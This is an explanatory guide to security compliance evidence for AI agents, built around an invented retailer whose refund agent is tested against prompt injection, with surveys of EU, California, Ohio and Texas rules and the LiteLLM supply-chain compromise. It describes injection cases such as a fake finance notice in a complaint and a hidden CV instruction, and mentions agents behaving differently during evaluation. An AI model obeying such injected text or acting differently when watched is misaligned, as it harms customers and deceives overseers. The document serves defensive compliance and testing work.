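# Security compliance evidence for AI systems: how guidance, audits and risk processes fit together

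## What has to be proved, and which documents can prove it

Security compliance evidence is the set of records an organisation uses to convince outsiders, or its own board, that it has taken proper care to secure a system. Organisations have produced such evidence for ordinary business software for decades. Customers send questionnaires before they sign a contract, auditors ask for access logs, and regulators and courts ask for much the same material after a breach. All of them now ask the same questions about AI systems that read customers' messages, look things up in internal databases and pay out money, but the established ways of answering only partly carry over.

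An organisation usually has to prove due diligence, meaning the care that a reasonable organisation would take in the circumstances, because nobody could prove that a system of any size is secure. A chatbot that suggests recipes calls for less care than one that moves money. What counts as reasonable also changes as new guidance appears. The *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a preliminary draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance on the security risks of AI. *Cybersecurity* (2026), from the accounting firm KPMG, suggests that regulators and others may come to use the NIST profile as a benchmark for diligence. A company that ignored the profile might then have to explain why, even though it had broken no rule.

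The online retailer in this example is invented, as are all its figures, tests and decisions. Its customer service department uses an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through tools. The agent answers 40,000 customer messages a month, reads order records and can issue refunds of up to $200 without human approval. It runs on a language model that belongs to a supplier. A large corporate customer, about to renew its contract, asks how the retailer knows that nobody can talk the agent into giving them money.

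The retailer will want to point to its controls. A control is a specific measure that reduces a risk, with someone responsible for it and a way to check that it works. The $200 limit is a control if a named person is responsible for it and somebody can test it, but a line in the staff handbook about using AI responsibly is not. Evidence is a record that lets someone else check a claim about a control, such as a log, a test result, an approval or an export of configuration settings. The head of engineering's promise that the limit works is a claim, and a log of the over-limit requests that the payment software refused is evidence for it. Assurance is justified confidence in a claim, and it usually comes from an independent examination. A company can have a lot of evidence but little assurance, for instance if it keeps years of logs that nobody outside the engineering team has ever opened.

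### Why AI systems are harder to vouch for

Most software gives the same result each time a tester enters the same thing. An auditor can ask for a $201 refund, watch the payment software refuse it, and rely on that result for as long as the code and its settings stay the same. A single test of a language model doesn't give that assurance. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cybersecurity agencies from five countries wrote together, warns that prompts that look identical can lead an agent to different actions. The model's output is partly random, and the surrounding text and data differ from one occasion to the next. If an attack works one time in a hundred, a tester who tries it once will almost certainly see it fail, and one who tries it a hundred times still has about a 37% chance of never seeing it succeed (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).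 The agencies add that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, so even a long run of good results may not describe what happens with real customers.

The supplier can also change the model. The retailer's tests cover only the version it tested, and a newer version may resist last month's attacks but fall to others. The six agencies therefore recommend evaluating agents under changes of model and tools. The draft NIST profile, as KPMG summarised it, includes continuous monitoring of models from suppliers. Suppliers update ordinary software too, but a programmer can often read the list of changes and work out which tests to repeat. A model release note such as "better at following instructions" is too vague for that.

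The most fundamental problem comes from language itself. Prompt injection is text placed in an AI system's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. It looks similar to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form field, such as the one for a surname, and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the user's data to the database separately, so the database never treats the data as a command.

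No such cure exists for language models, as David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. A model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and it receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's message as one stream. In one of the article's examples, a recruiter's system scores CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the system to approve it for interview. Developers can make attacks harder by marking which text is data or training the model to give their own instructions priority, but these measures do not create the missing boundary between instructions and data. David C concluded that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. This conclusion is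 based on how the models work, not on a measurement, and research on defences continues. But it means that the retailer cannot honestly tell its corporate customer that the agent is immune, and that it should distrust any vendor who offers to make it so.

Finally, the retailer often cannot look inside the model. It sees the text that goes in and the text and actions that come out, but otherwise depends on what the supplier chooses to disclose. Logs provide only some of the missing information. The six agencies describe agents' logs as bulky, repetitive and loosely structured. They give the example of a procurement agent that an attacker steers into approving payments. Because the agent acts under its own trusted identity, the audit log looks legitimate. The retailer has the same problem, because its log entry for a $180 refund is the same whether the customer was entitled to the money or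 tricked the agent into paying.

All of these difficulties concern the model or its decisions. The refund software, the order database and the card processor are ordinary programs, so ordinary tests can check claims about them. David C recommended safeguards of this kind, outside the model and with fixed behaviour, for security reasons. It is also much easier to prove that they work.

### One threat in five documents

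Suppose a customer sends the retailer a complaint in which one paragraph imitates a notice from the finance department, telling the agent to refund the purchase immediately and waive the return. Five documents might be relevant to this threat.

MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* is an entry in ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, written by security researchers and used by engineers to plan defences. It describes how an adversary can craft inputs that make a model ignore its original instructions and follow the adversary's. The entry proves that the threat is public knowledge, but it contains nothing about the retailer's agent. Sending the customer a copy would prove only that the retailer knew of the danger, which might count against the retailer after a loss.

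A high rank in a catalogue also doesn't show how often an attack happens. Experts put prompt injection first in the 2026 list of top risks from OWASP (2026), a non-profit security foundation. It would have missed the top ten on recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes this to teams fighting the attack hard, so that fewer clean cases reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would look the same if the attack were rarer than practitioners believe. Catalogues serve a different purpose, which *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), NIST's newest draft taxonomy of attacks, describes as providing a common language for standards and practice guides to draw on.

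The control statement is the first document about the retailer itself. The manager who will answer for the control writes it, usually with help from compliance staff, and the engineers who build it, the testers and later the auditor all work from it. The retailer's might read:

> The refund service checks every request from the agent before paying. It refuses the request if total refunds on the order would exceed $200 or the price paid, if the order belongs to a different customer, or if the money would go to any card except the one used for the purchase. The head of payments owns this control. The payments team tests it every quarter and after any change to the agent, its tools or the supplier's model.

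A clever message may persuade the model, but it has no effect on the refund service, which never receives it. This fits the interim advice that the NCSC published in August 2026 after several incidents with AI agents. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the agency told organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model. Companies may not always have to draft such statements from scratch, since NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* announced plans for "fully-specified sets of cybersecurity controls" for several uses of AI, including single agents.

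The statement proves that the retailer chose a specific measure and put a person in charge of it, but it doesn't prove that anyone built the measure. The measure also wouldn't stop a customer from persuading the agent to refund $150 on their own order, to their own card, while they keep the goods.

To show how the agent responds to an attack, someone has to attack it and record what happens. The retailer's testers write 60 versions of the fake finance notice and send each one five times, which makes 300 runs. In 41 of them, the agent asks the refund service for something outside the limits, and the service refuses every time. In nine runs, the agent pays a refund that is within the limits but against the returns policy. The testers record the date, the model version, the settings, the exact messages and every request the agent made. The head of payments reads the results first, and the auditor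 reads them some months later.

The refusals in this test record come from fixed code, so 41 out of 41 is strong evidence that the limits will hold against similar requests in future. The nine wrongful refunds, 3% of the runs, are weaker evidence because they give only an estimate for these 60 wordings and this version of the model. Attackers can use many other wordings. David C made the same point about filters that block known bad phrases, which anyone can get around by rephrasing the attack. The record doesn't show how the agent would fare against a patient attacker who adjusts each message based on the last reply.

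So far, all the evidence about the retailer has come from the retailer itself. In a self-assessment, an organisation examines itself and reports the result, for example by filling in a customer's questionnaire. This is cheap and quick, but its value depends on how far the reader trusts the organisation. In an attestation, an independent practitioner examines a claim by the organisation's management and signs an opinion on it. One example is a SOC 2 report, which a certified public accountant issues. In a certification, a certifying body decides that an organisation or product meets a standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for the management of AI, and issues a certificate. An attestation report usually shows what the auditor tested and what went wrong, while a certificate on its own gives the decision and little of the reasoning.

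The retailer chooses an attestation, whose most important reader is its corporate customer. The auditor looks for operating effectiveness, which means that the control worked throughout a period, not just that it was well designed on one day. The auditor samples refunds from a twelve-month period, confirms that the service checked each one, and compares the test dates with the dates on which the agent or the model changed. The auditor finds one exception, in which the supplier replaced the model in June and the payments team repeated its tests three weeks late.

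The customer learns from this report that an outside auditor checked whether the retailer kept its promises and found one lapse. The retailer could not have established this by its own word. But the auditor's opinion is only about the claim that management put forward. If that claim covers only the limits in the refund service, the opinion does not extend to the nine wrongful refunds, and the report is not a verdict on the agent's security. The auditor could have reached this opinion without sending the agent any hostile messages.

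Someone still has to decide whether to live with the 3%. The risk that remains once controls are in place is the residual risk, and a risk acceptance is a recorded decision to live with it, made by someone with the authority to do so. The manager responsible for the agent writes a paper, the board decides, and the company secretary minutes the decision. Executives act on the minute, and a regulator or a court may read it years later. David C advised that the people who own the risk should know that no product can remove the residual risk of prompt injection, and that a system unable to tolerate that risk may be a poor use for a language model. According to Greenberg's *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment*, the NCSC advised in May 2026 that an organisation should not deploy an agent if it cannot understand, monitor or contain what the agent does. The Australian Signals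 Directorate and its partner agencies recommend confining agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The retailer's board has to judge for itself whether $200 refunds count as low-risk.

The board's paper assumes that 1% of the month's messages, 400 of them, are attempts at fraud. If 3% of those succeed, the agent pays 12 wrongful refunds, at most $2,400. The 3% is the weak assumption, because if customers started sharing a wording that works half the time, the same 400 attempts would cost up to $40,000. The board therefore accepts losses of up to $5,000 a month and orders the head of customer service to switch off the refund tool if they go higher. It will review the decision in six months, or sooner if the supplier changes the model. This is in line with the NCSC's August advice, which, as Mascellino reported, called for named responsibility for agents, a way to halt them immediately and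 regular reassessment of how much autonomy they should have.

The minute proves that people with authority knew of the risk, had figures in front of them and set a condition for stopping. It does not prove that the figures were right, and the 1% was a guess. It also does not prove that $5,000 a month was a reasonable loss to accept, because that depends on what the retailer owes its customers, its regulators and the companies it has contracts with.

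## Finding out which duties apply and what each accepts as proof

A duty to secure the agent can come from a law, a contract or a voluntary standard. Regulators and courts enforce laws, and the other party enforces a contract. Nobody can enforce a voluntary standard directly, but a law or contract may refer to it, and a court may consult it when deciding what counted as reasonable care. The people who review the evidence accept different kinds of proof, so the retailer should find out what each one wants before it pays anyone to collect evidence.

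The duties that apply here depend on some further invented facts. The retailer is headquartered in Ohio and has 300 employees and annual revenue of $80 million. It sells throughout the United States and in the European Union, and it holds personal information about 300,000 Californians.

The retailer's contracts set the nearest deadlines. The corporate customer's contract requires "reasonable security" and a SOC 2 report every year, and the customer can reject any other document, however good the security it describes. The retailer also agreed to follow PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, when its bank began processing its card payments, so the standard binds the retailer even though no legislature wrote it. The largest merchants prove compliance with an outside assessor's report, but a retailer of this size can usually complete a self-assessment questionnaire instead.

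### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI, in force since August 2024. Many of its heaviest duties apply to providers of high-risk systems. A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it to use under its own name. A system is high-risk if it is part of the safety equipment of certain regulated products, or if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness.

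A refund agent fits neither description. Under Article 50, the retailer must make sure EU customers know they are dealing with an AI, but the high-risk duties don't apply. An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), matters more to the retailer because the agent reads order records. The GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, regular testing of that security, and the ability to demonstrate both.

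The high-risk duties are still worth knowing because they are probably the most detailed legal account so far of what proof of AI security should contain, and large customers may copy them into contracts.

Article 9 requires a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider has to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also has to test the system against measures and probability thresholds set beforehand. The retailer's board chose an acceptable loss only after seeing the test results. If the agent were high-risk, the provider would have had to write down an acceptable rate before testing began.

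Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A high-risk system has to resist outsiders who try to change its behavior by exploiting its weaknesses. The article lists several attacks, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. It does not mention prompt injection by name, but prompt injection fits the general description. The provider's measures have to be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, so the provider does not have to prove that the system is immune to attack.

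The remaining duties concern records. Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on sale and keep it current. The documentation must cover the cybersecurity measures and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically, and providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 17 requires a quality management system, with written procedures for areas such as design, testing and incident reporting, and named responsibilities. The main readers of these records are national authorities and notified bodies, organisations that governments designate to assess products. For most uses in Annex III, however, the provider assesses itself and signs a declaration.

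None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also lets smaller companies use a simplified documentation form. A vendor that advertises "AI Act compliance" for a high-risk system in December 2026 is describing its preparations for duties that do not yet apply.

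The lawmakers gave late standards as one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, gets a presumption of conformity, so an authority that doubts the system has to show where it falls short. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

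CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced a standard for quality management systems in July, and the standard took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other standards were still in development that month. A provider that follows the new standard can therefore be presumed to have its procedures in order, but no harmonised AI standard covers Article 15, so the provider must argue from its own evidence there.

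ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the EU AI Act, so a supplier's certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the Act, though it may be decent evidence of orderly management. According to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act.

The amendment offers another way to satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15. It applies to high-risk systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for hardware and software products. Such a system counts as meeting the cybersecurity part if it meets that law's security requirements and its declaration of conformity demonstrates the protection that Article 15 demands. Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are also at an early stage. The first appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's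 *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, possibly including the retailer's supplier, have separate duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must test it adversarially, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties have applied since August 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported.

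Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signatories describe their approach in a Safety and Security Framework, which must state who holds four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a checklist for this. But the Code gives no presumption of conformity, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for these models.

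Article 55 protects the model against theft and tampering, and the public against large-scale harm. A supplier could comply fully and a customer could still talk the retailer's agent into a $150 refund, so the retailer should not treat its supplier's compliance as proof that its own agent is secure.

### California's audit rule

California's cybersecurity audit rule will affect the retailer more than any other American rule. Regulations that took effect on 1 January 2026 require certain businesses to have a cybersecurity audit every year (California Privacy Protection Agency, *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*). They apply to companies that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. They also apply to companies with revenue above about $26.6 million that handle the personal information of at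 least 250,000 Californians, or sensitive information about at least 50,000. The retailer is covered because it handles the personal information of 300,000 Californians.

The deadline depends on revenue. Businesses with more than $100 million must file their first certification by 1 April 2028, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). Those with between $50 million and $100 million have until 1 April 2029, and smaller ones until 1 April 2030. Data Protection Report's *Getting Ready for California's New Cybersecurity Audit Requirements* (2026) notes that each audit covers a set period, which for the retailer is the calendar year 2028. The retailer has to be producing good records by January 2028, because it can't create them afterwards.

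For anyone collecting evidence, the most important rule in section 7122(d) is that no audit finding may "rely primarily on assertions or attestations by the business's management" (text reproduced by the compliance site myctrl.tools). Findings must rest mainly on specific evidence that the auditor considers appropriate, such as documents, sampling, tests and interviews. It is therefore not enough for the head of payments to say that the team tests the refund limits every quarter. The auditor would want the four dated test records and might repeat one of the tests.

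Assertions and evidence overlap, because interviews count as evidence and consist of people asserting things. An auditor could reasonably give much more weight to a tester who explains how she ran a test and what failed than to a director's letter confirming that testing took place. "Primarily" also allows some reliance on management, as long as the finding would stand without it.

The regulation's terms "attestations" and "certification" can be misleading because both refer to a company's own signed statements. The attestations it treats as weak evidence come from the company's managers, and don't include independent opinions such as a SOC 2 report. The certification is a yearly statement to the regulator that the business completed the audit, and no certifying body is involved.

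The auditor can be an employee but must be independent. Wilson Elser's *California's CCPA New Cybersecurity Audit Rules* explains that auditors must not have developed, run or made recommendations about the security programme they examine. The retailer's payments team therefore can't audit the limits it tests. The senior internal auditor must report to an executive who has no direct responsibility for the programme.

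The audit report must identify the policies examined, the criteria and the evidence behind each finding, according to Ropes & Gray's *California's CCPA Cybersecurity Audit Rule Takes Effect* (2026). The auditor also decides which of 18 listed components apply, including access controls, logging, vulnerability testing and supplier oversight. None of the 18 is specific to AI, but the agent belongs in the audit because it reads personal information. The report must describe gaps in detail and include a plan for fixing them. A business need not submit the full report, according to Wyrick Robbins' *California's New CCPA Cybersecurity Audit Regulations*. However, it must keep the report and the supporting evidence for at least five years, according to Linford & Co's *CCPA Cybersecurity Audit Requirements*, so an investigator could read the report long after the audit.

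The retailer may be able to reuse audit work it has already paid for. Faegre Drinker's *Cybersecurity Audits Under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)* notes that an audit prepared for another purpose is acceptable if it meets California's requirements "either on its own or through supplementation". The retailer's SOC 2 report would need a lot of supplementation because it covers limits on refunds, while California's requirements concern unauthorised access to personal information, such as a stranger persuading the agent to read out somebody else's order.

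Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) compared the 18 components with four established frameworks, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and ISO/IEC 27001. A table of such matches, which compliance staff call a crosswalk, can show where one record might serve two readers, but matching headings don't mean the record would satisfy both.

### Duties that arrive through a customer

Some laws do not bind the retailer but may affect it through the companies it sells to. New York's Department of Financial Services applies its cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, to the banks, insurers and other firms it licenses. In October 2024 the department sent these firms a letter about AI, explaining how existing duties, such as risk assessment and access control, apply to deepfake fraud, attacks that use AI, large stores of data and dependence on suppliers. The letter added no new requirements.

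By 15 April each year, a regulated firm must either certify that it materially complied with Part 500 during the previous year or acknowledge in writing that it didn't. The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer both sign, and the firm keeps the supporting records for five years. Part 500 also requires policies on the security of outside service providers. If the retailer's corporate customer were a New York insurer, the insurer's questions about the agent would probably come from those policies, and the retailer's answers would help support the insurer's certification.

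Defence contractors face a similar duty, though its details are not yet settled. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, orders the US Department of Defense to develop a security framework for AI and machine learning. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?*, the framework will apply to companies contracted to develop, deploy, store or host the AI it covers. AGORA's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, adds that the department must weigh the costs of its requirements against their benefits.

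Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework. It required only a plan with milestones and a status update to Congress by 16 June 2026. Crowell & Moring compare it with CMMC, the department's existing cybersecurity scheme for contractors, which began with a similar provision in the act for fiscal 2020. CMMC took years to come into effect, and many contractors were still unprepared. A company that hopes to sell AI to the department can start keeping test records and configuration histories now, since almost any framework would require them, but it would be premature to buy a product marketed for section 1513 compliance.

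### Defences for companies that follow a framework

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 rewards businesses for good security instead of requiring it. It gives them an affirmative defence, a reason that defeats a claim if the defendant can prove it. The defence applies to tort claims (claims for harm that do not depend on a contract) alleging that poor security led to a data breach. The business must have created, maintained and complied with a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a framework listed in the statute. The listed frameworks include NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, the CIS Controls (a prioritised list of security measures from the non-profit Center for Internet Security) and the ISO/IEC 27000 family. When a framework is revised, the business has a year to conform to the new version.

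This would help the retailer if the agent disclosed customers' records and the customers sued in Ohio. It would not help against the corporate customer's claim for breach of contract, or against a regulator in another state. The retailer would also need records from before the data breach, because a programme written afterwards would not show what care it had taken. The statute does not mention AI. NIST's draft profile applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI systems, so following it would probably strengthen the argument that the programme conforms, but an Ohio court would have to decide that.

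Texas has two laws of this kind, and they are easy to confuse. The first, in force since September 2025, protects businesses with fewer than 250 employees from exemplary damages (extra damages meant as punishment) after a data breach if they had a suitable cybersecurity programme. They may still have to pay ordinary compensation. The programme requirements increase with size, from password rules and staff training for the smallest firms to a full recognised framework for those with at least 100 employees. The retailer has 300 employees, so this law does not protect it.

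The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits certain intentional misuses of AI, such as encouraging people to harm themselves, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways. These include adversarial testing and, if the company substantially complies with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or a similar framework, an internal review. Compliance alone is not enough, although the defence is sometimes described as a safe harbour for following NIST. The Act does not set a general security standard, so the defence would be of little use to a retailer whose AI agent leaked data.

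### How voluntary guidance becomes the yardstick

A voluntary document can also gain legal weight where no statute names it, mainly through the law of negligence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court considered two tugs that had lost their barges in a storm. Neither had a working radio to receive the forecast, and most tug owners did not supply one. Judge Learned Hand still found the tugs unseaworthy, reasoning that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Common practice and expert recommendations are evidence of reasonable care, but neither is conclusive.

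Hand later expressed the idea as an inequality, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that someone tricks the agent into revealing 10,000 customers' orders, at a cost to them of $50 each. L is $500,000, and P × L is $10,000 a year. If it costs $4,000 a year to restrict the agent to the orders of the customer who is logged in, and this would prevent the leak, then leaving it out is negligent. Paying staff $1 to check each of the year's 480,000 replies would cost $480,000, and the formula does not demand it.

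In real cases, nobody knows P to within a factor of ten, so published guidance matters. Once NIST, OWASP and several national agencies have described an attack, a company can hardly argue that the attack was unforeseeable. If the same guidance recommends a cheap precaution, the company will also struggle to argue that it didn't know of one.

Regulators can go further than courts. In a 2016 report on data breaches, California's attorney general, Kamala Harris, said that an organisation that failed to implement all the CIS Controls relevant to it lacked reasonable security. The state's new audit rule may set a similar standard. California law already requires reasonable security, and Jim Dempsey argued in *California adopts cybersecurity audit rule outlining reasonable cybersecurity* that the rule's 18 components are in effect the regulator's definition of it. Wyrick Robbins therefore advise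 every business subject to the state's privacy law to measure itself against the rule, even if it does not need an audit. The advice is sensible, but it rests on lawyers' interpretation, which does not bind a court. The rule also lets the auditor decide which components apply, so it is a loose definition at best.

There are good arguments against using voluntary frameworks this way. Many frameworks list outcomes for each organisation to adapt, so two companies can follow the same one and do quite different things. Andrea Arias, a lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, made this point in 2016 when she wrote that there was really no such thing as complying with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. AI guidance is also new and changes fast, so it would be unfair to judge a decision from early 2025 by advice that appeared months later.

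Treating advice as a legal minimum could also make the advice worse. Experts can recommend ambitious measures when nobody will be sued for falling short of them. If each recommendation might be used against companies in court, they have a reason to lobby for weaker wording or avoid adopting the framework. Ohio's legislators seem to have anticipated this, since they declared that their Act was not meant to create a minimum standard.

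Standards also raise a concern about legitimacy, because most of the people who write them are not legislators. This concern has already come up in Europe, where harmonised standards have legal effect. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained about how the AI standards were being developed, according to the European Commission's reply to the resulting inquiry. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman called for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

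These objections are strong against treating a framework as conclusive proof of care or negligence, but much weaker against treating it as evidence, which is all that *The T.J. Hooper* supports. The retailer doesn't have to follow every recommendation, but it should write down which ones it rejected, when and why. On the Australian Signals Directorate's advice about low-risk tasks, for instance, a dated note explaining why the $200 limit makes the risk acceptable would be much more persuasive in court than an explanation the retailer first offers after a loss.

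### The retailer's list

New York's Part 500, section 1513 and the Texas damages law drop out. The following duties and possible claims remain.

| Duty | Accepted proof | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with the corporate customer: reasonable security, reviewed every year | SOC 2 report covering the agent | The customer's security and purchasing staff |
| Card-payment contract: PCI DSS, every year | Self-assessment questionnaire, with records to support the answers | The retailer's bank |
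| California's audit rule: first audit covers 2028, certification due 1 April 2029 | Independent audit report based on specific evidence, plus a signed certification of completion | The California Privacy Protection Agency receives the certification; the retailer's management, and possibly an investigator, read the report |
| GDPR: security appropriate to the risk, already in force | Records of security measures, regular tests and the reasons for choosing them | A European data protection authority |
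| EU AI Act: telling customers that they are dealing with an AI, since 2 August 2026 | The notice as customers see it, and a note of why the agent is not high-risk | A national market surveillance authority |
| Negligence law: reasonable care towards people whose data the agent can read | Dated risk decisions, test records and reasons for rejecting published advice; for Ohio's defence, a written programme that conforms to a listed framework | A court |

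## Drawing the system's boundary and collecting suppliers' evidence

Each of those readers will want to know what "the agent" includes. The system boundary sets which components, people and suppliers an assessment covers. A boundary around the language model alone would leave out the refund service, where the retailer has its best evidence, while one around the whole company would make the assessment too large to finish.

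A practical way to find the boundary is to follow one message. A customer types a complaint into the website's chat window. The retailer's chat program adds the system prompt (standing instructions that tell the model how to behave), the returns policy and the customer's order record. It sends all this to the supplier's model through a gateway library, software that lets a program call models from many companies in the same way. The model returns a request to refund $60. The refund service checks the request and passes it to the card processor, and the chat program logs the exchange. Everything except the model and the card processor runs on computers the retailer rents from a cloud host.

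The engineers then ask who can change each of these things, which adds people the message never reaches, such as the employee who edits the system prompt and the contractor who maintains the chat program. The retailer leaves the card processor outside the boundary because the processor has its own PCI DSS assessment. It records this reason because an auditor may otherwise suspect it of leaving out something awkward.

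### Parts lists for AI

Software companies already have a standard form for part of this inventory. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* defines a software bill of materials (SBOM) as a "nested inventory" of the elements in an application. The nesting matters because libraries contain other libraries, so a program may depend on code its developers never chose. SBOMs are machine-readable, so when researchers announce a flaw in a library, a company can search its lists instead of asking every team. In July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its foreign partners updated the recommended contents in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*.

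An AI bill of materials extends the list to models and data. In May, the G7 (2026) published minimum elements for one, which supplement those for software in general because AI systems are also software. OffSeq's *G7 Countries Release AI SBOM Guidance* lists seven groups of information: the bill of materials itself, models, datasets, infrastructure, security controls, system properties and performance. The guidance is voluntary, though Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests it could help companies meet some duties under the EU AI Act. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI says it expects the guidance to change as AI develops.

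The two main file formats are CycloneDX, from OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both have fields for a model's name, version, supplier, licence, training data and known limitations. They are better at describing what a system contains than what it is allowed to do. The retailer can list its refund service as a component, but it will probably have to record the $200 limit, the reason for it and who owns it in a free-text field or a separate document.

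For a library, the retailer can record a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents that changes whenever the file does. When a model runs on the supplier's computers, the retailer never holds the model's file, so it can record only the name and version that the supplier reports. Suppliers often offer both a general model name, which moves to newer versions automatically, and a dated name, which stays with one version. The retailer should use the dated name where it can, so that it can repeat its tests before it switches versions, rather than three weeks afterwards as it did in June. It will still have to switch eventually, when the supplier retires the old version.

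### What each party can show

Responsibility for an AI system usually falls to three parties. The model provider trains the model and secures the service that runs it. The application builder, here the retailer, chooses the prompt, the data and the tools, and decides how much the agent may do without approval. Users control their own accounts. For instance, when a buyer leaves the corporate customer, only that customer knows to close the buyer's login.

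Each party can supply evidence only about its own part of the system. The corporate customer can produce a list of employees with logins. The retailer can produce configuration exports, test records and logs. The provider can usually offer a system card and an audit report, and these two documents cover quite different things.

A system card is a developer's account of a model, normally published when the model comes out. It describes tests of the model's abilities and safety, sometimes including its resistance to prompt injection. Those results may help the retailer choose between models, but the developer ran the tests itself, with its own prompts and tools rather than the retailer's. For the provider's SOC 2 report, an independent auditor examines the company's controls, such as who can read customers' data and how staff approve changes to the service, but not the model's resistance to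 attack. The retailer also has to check that the report covers the service it buys.

Customers often skip the list of "complementary user entity controls" in SOC 2 reports. These are measures that the provider assumes its customers carry out, and the provider's own controls may not be enough without them. Typical items include keeping access keys secret, replacing leaked keys, removing access when staff leave and watching for unusual activity. The retailer should copy each item into its own list of controls, with an owner and a record. Otherwise, the keys may go unprotected even if both companies have good paperwork.

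Companies do neglect their share of the security work. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan by the security company Wiz of roughly 3,000 internet-facing installations of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway library. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login at all. LiteLLM's developers could make it harder to leave an installation unprotected, but only the company that runs it can change its key.

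### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM's users also depended on something they could not control, which was how its developers published new versions. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious releases, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python libraries. The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to the attacker. A gateway is an attractive target because it holds a company's keys to every model provider it uses, as Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* pointed out. (Mozilla.ai offers a competing gateway.)

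The attacker got in through Trivy, a security tool that LiteLLM's build pipeline used to scan for known vulnerabilities. Five days earlier, attackers had published malicious versions of Trivy. The pipeline, which automatically tests and publishes new versions of LiteLLM, installed the newest Trivy every time it ran and never checked the file, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. LiteLLM also kept long-lived publishing credentials in the pipeline's environment variables, where other programs in the pipeline could read them, TechInformed reported. The malicious Trivy exposed the token for publishing on PyPI, and the attacker used it to upload the two releases directly. The malware was never in LiteLLM's public source code, so nobody could have found it by reviewing that code.

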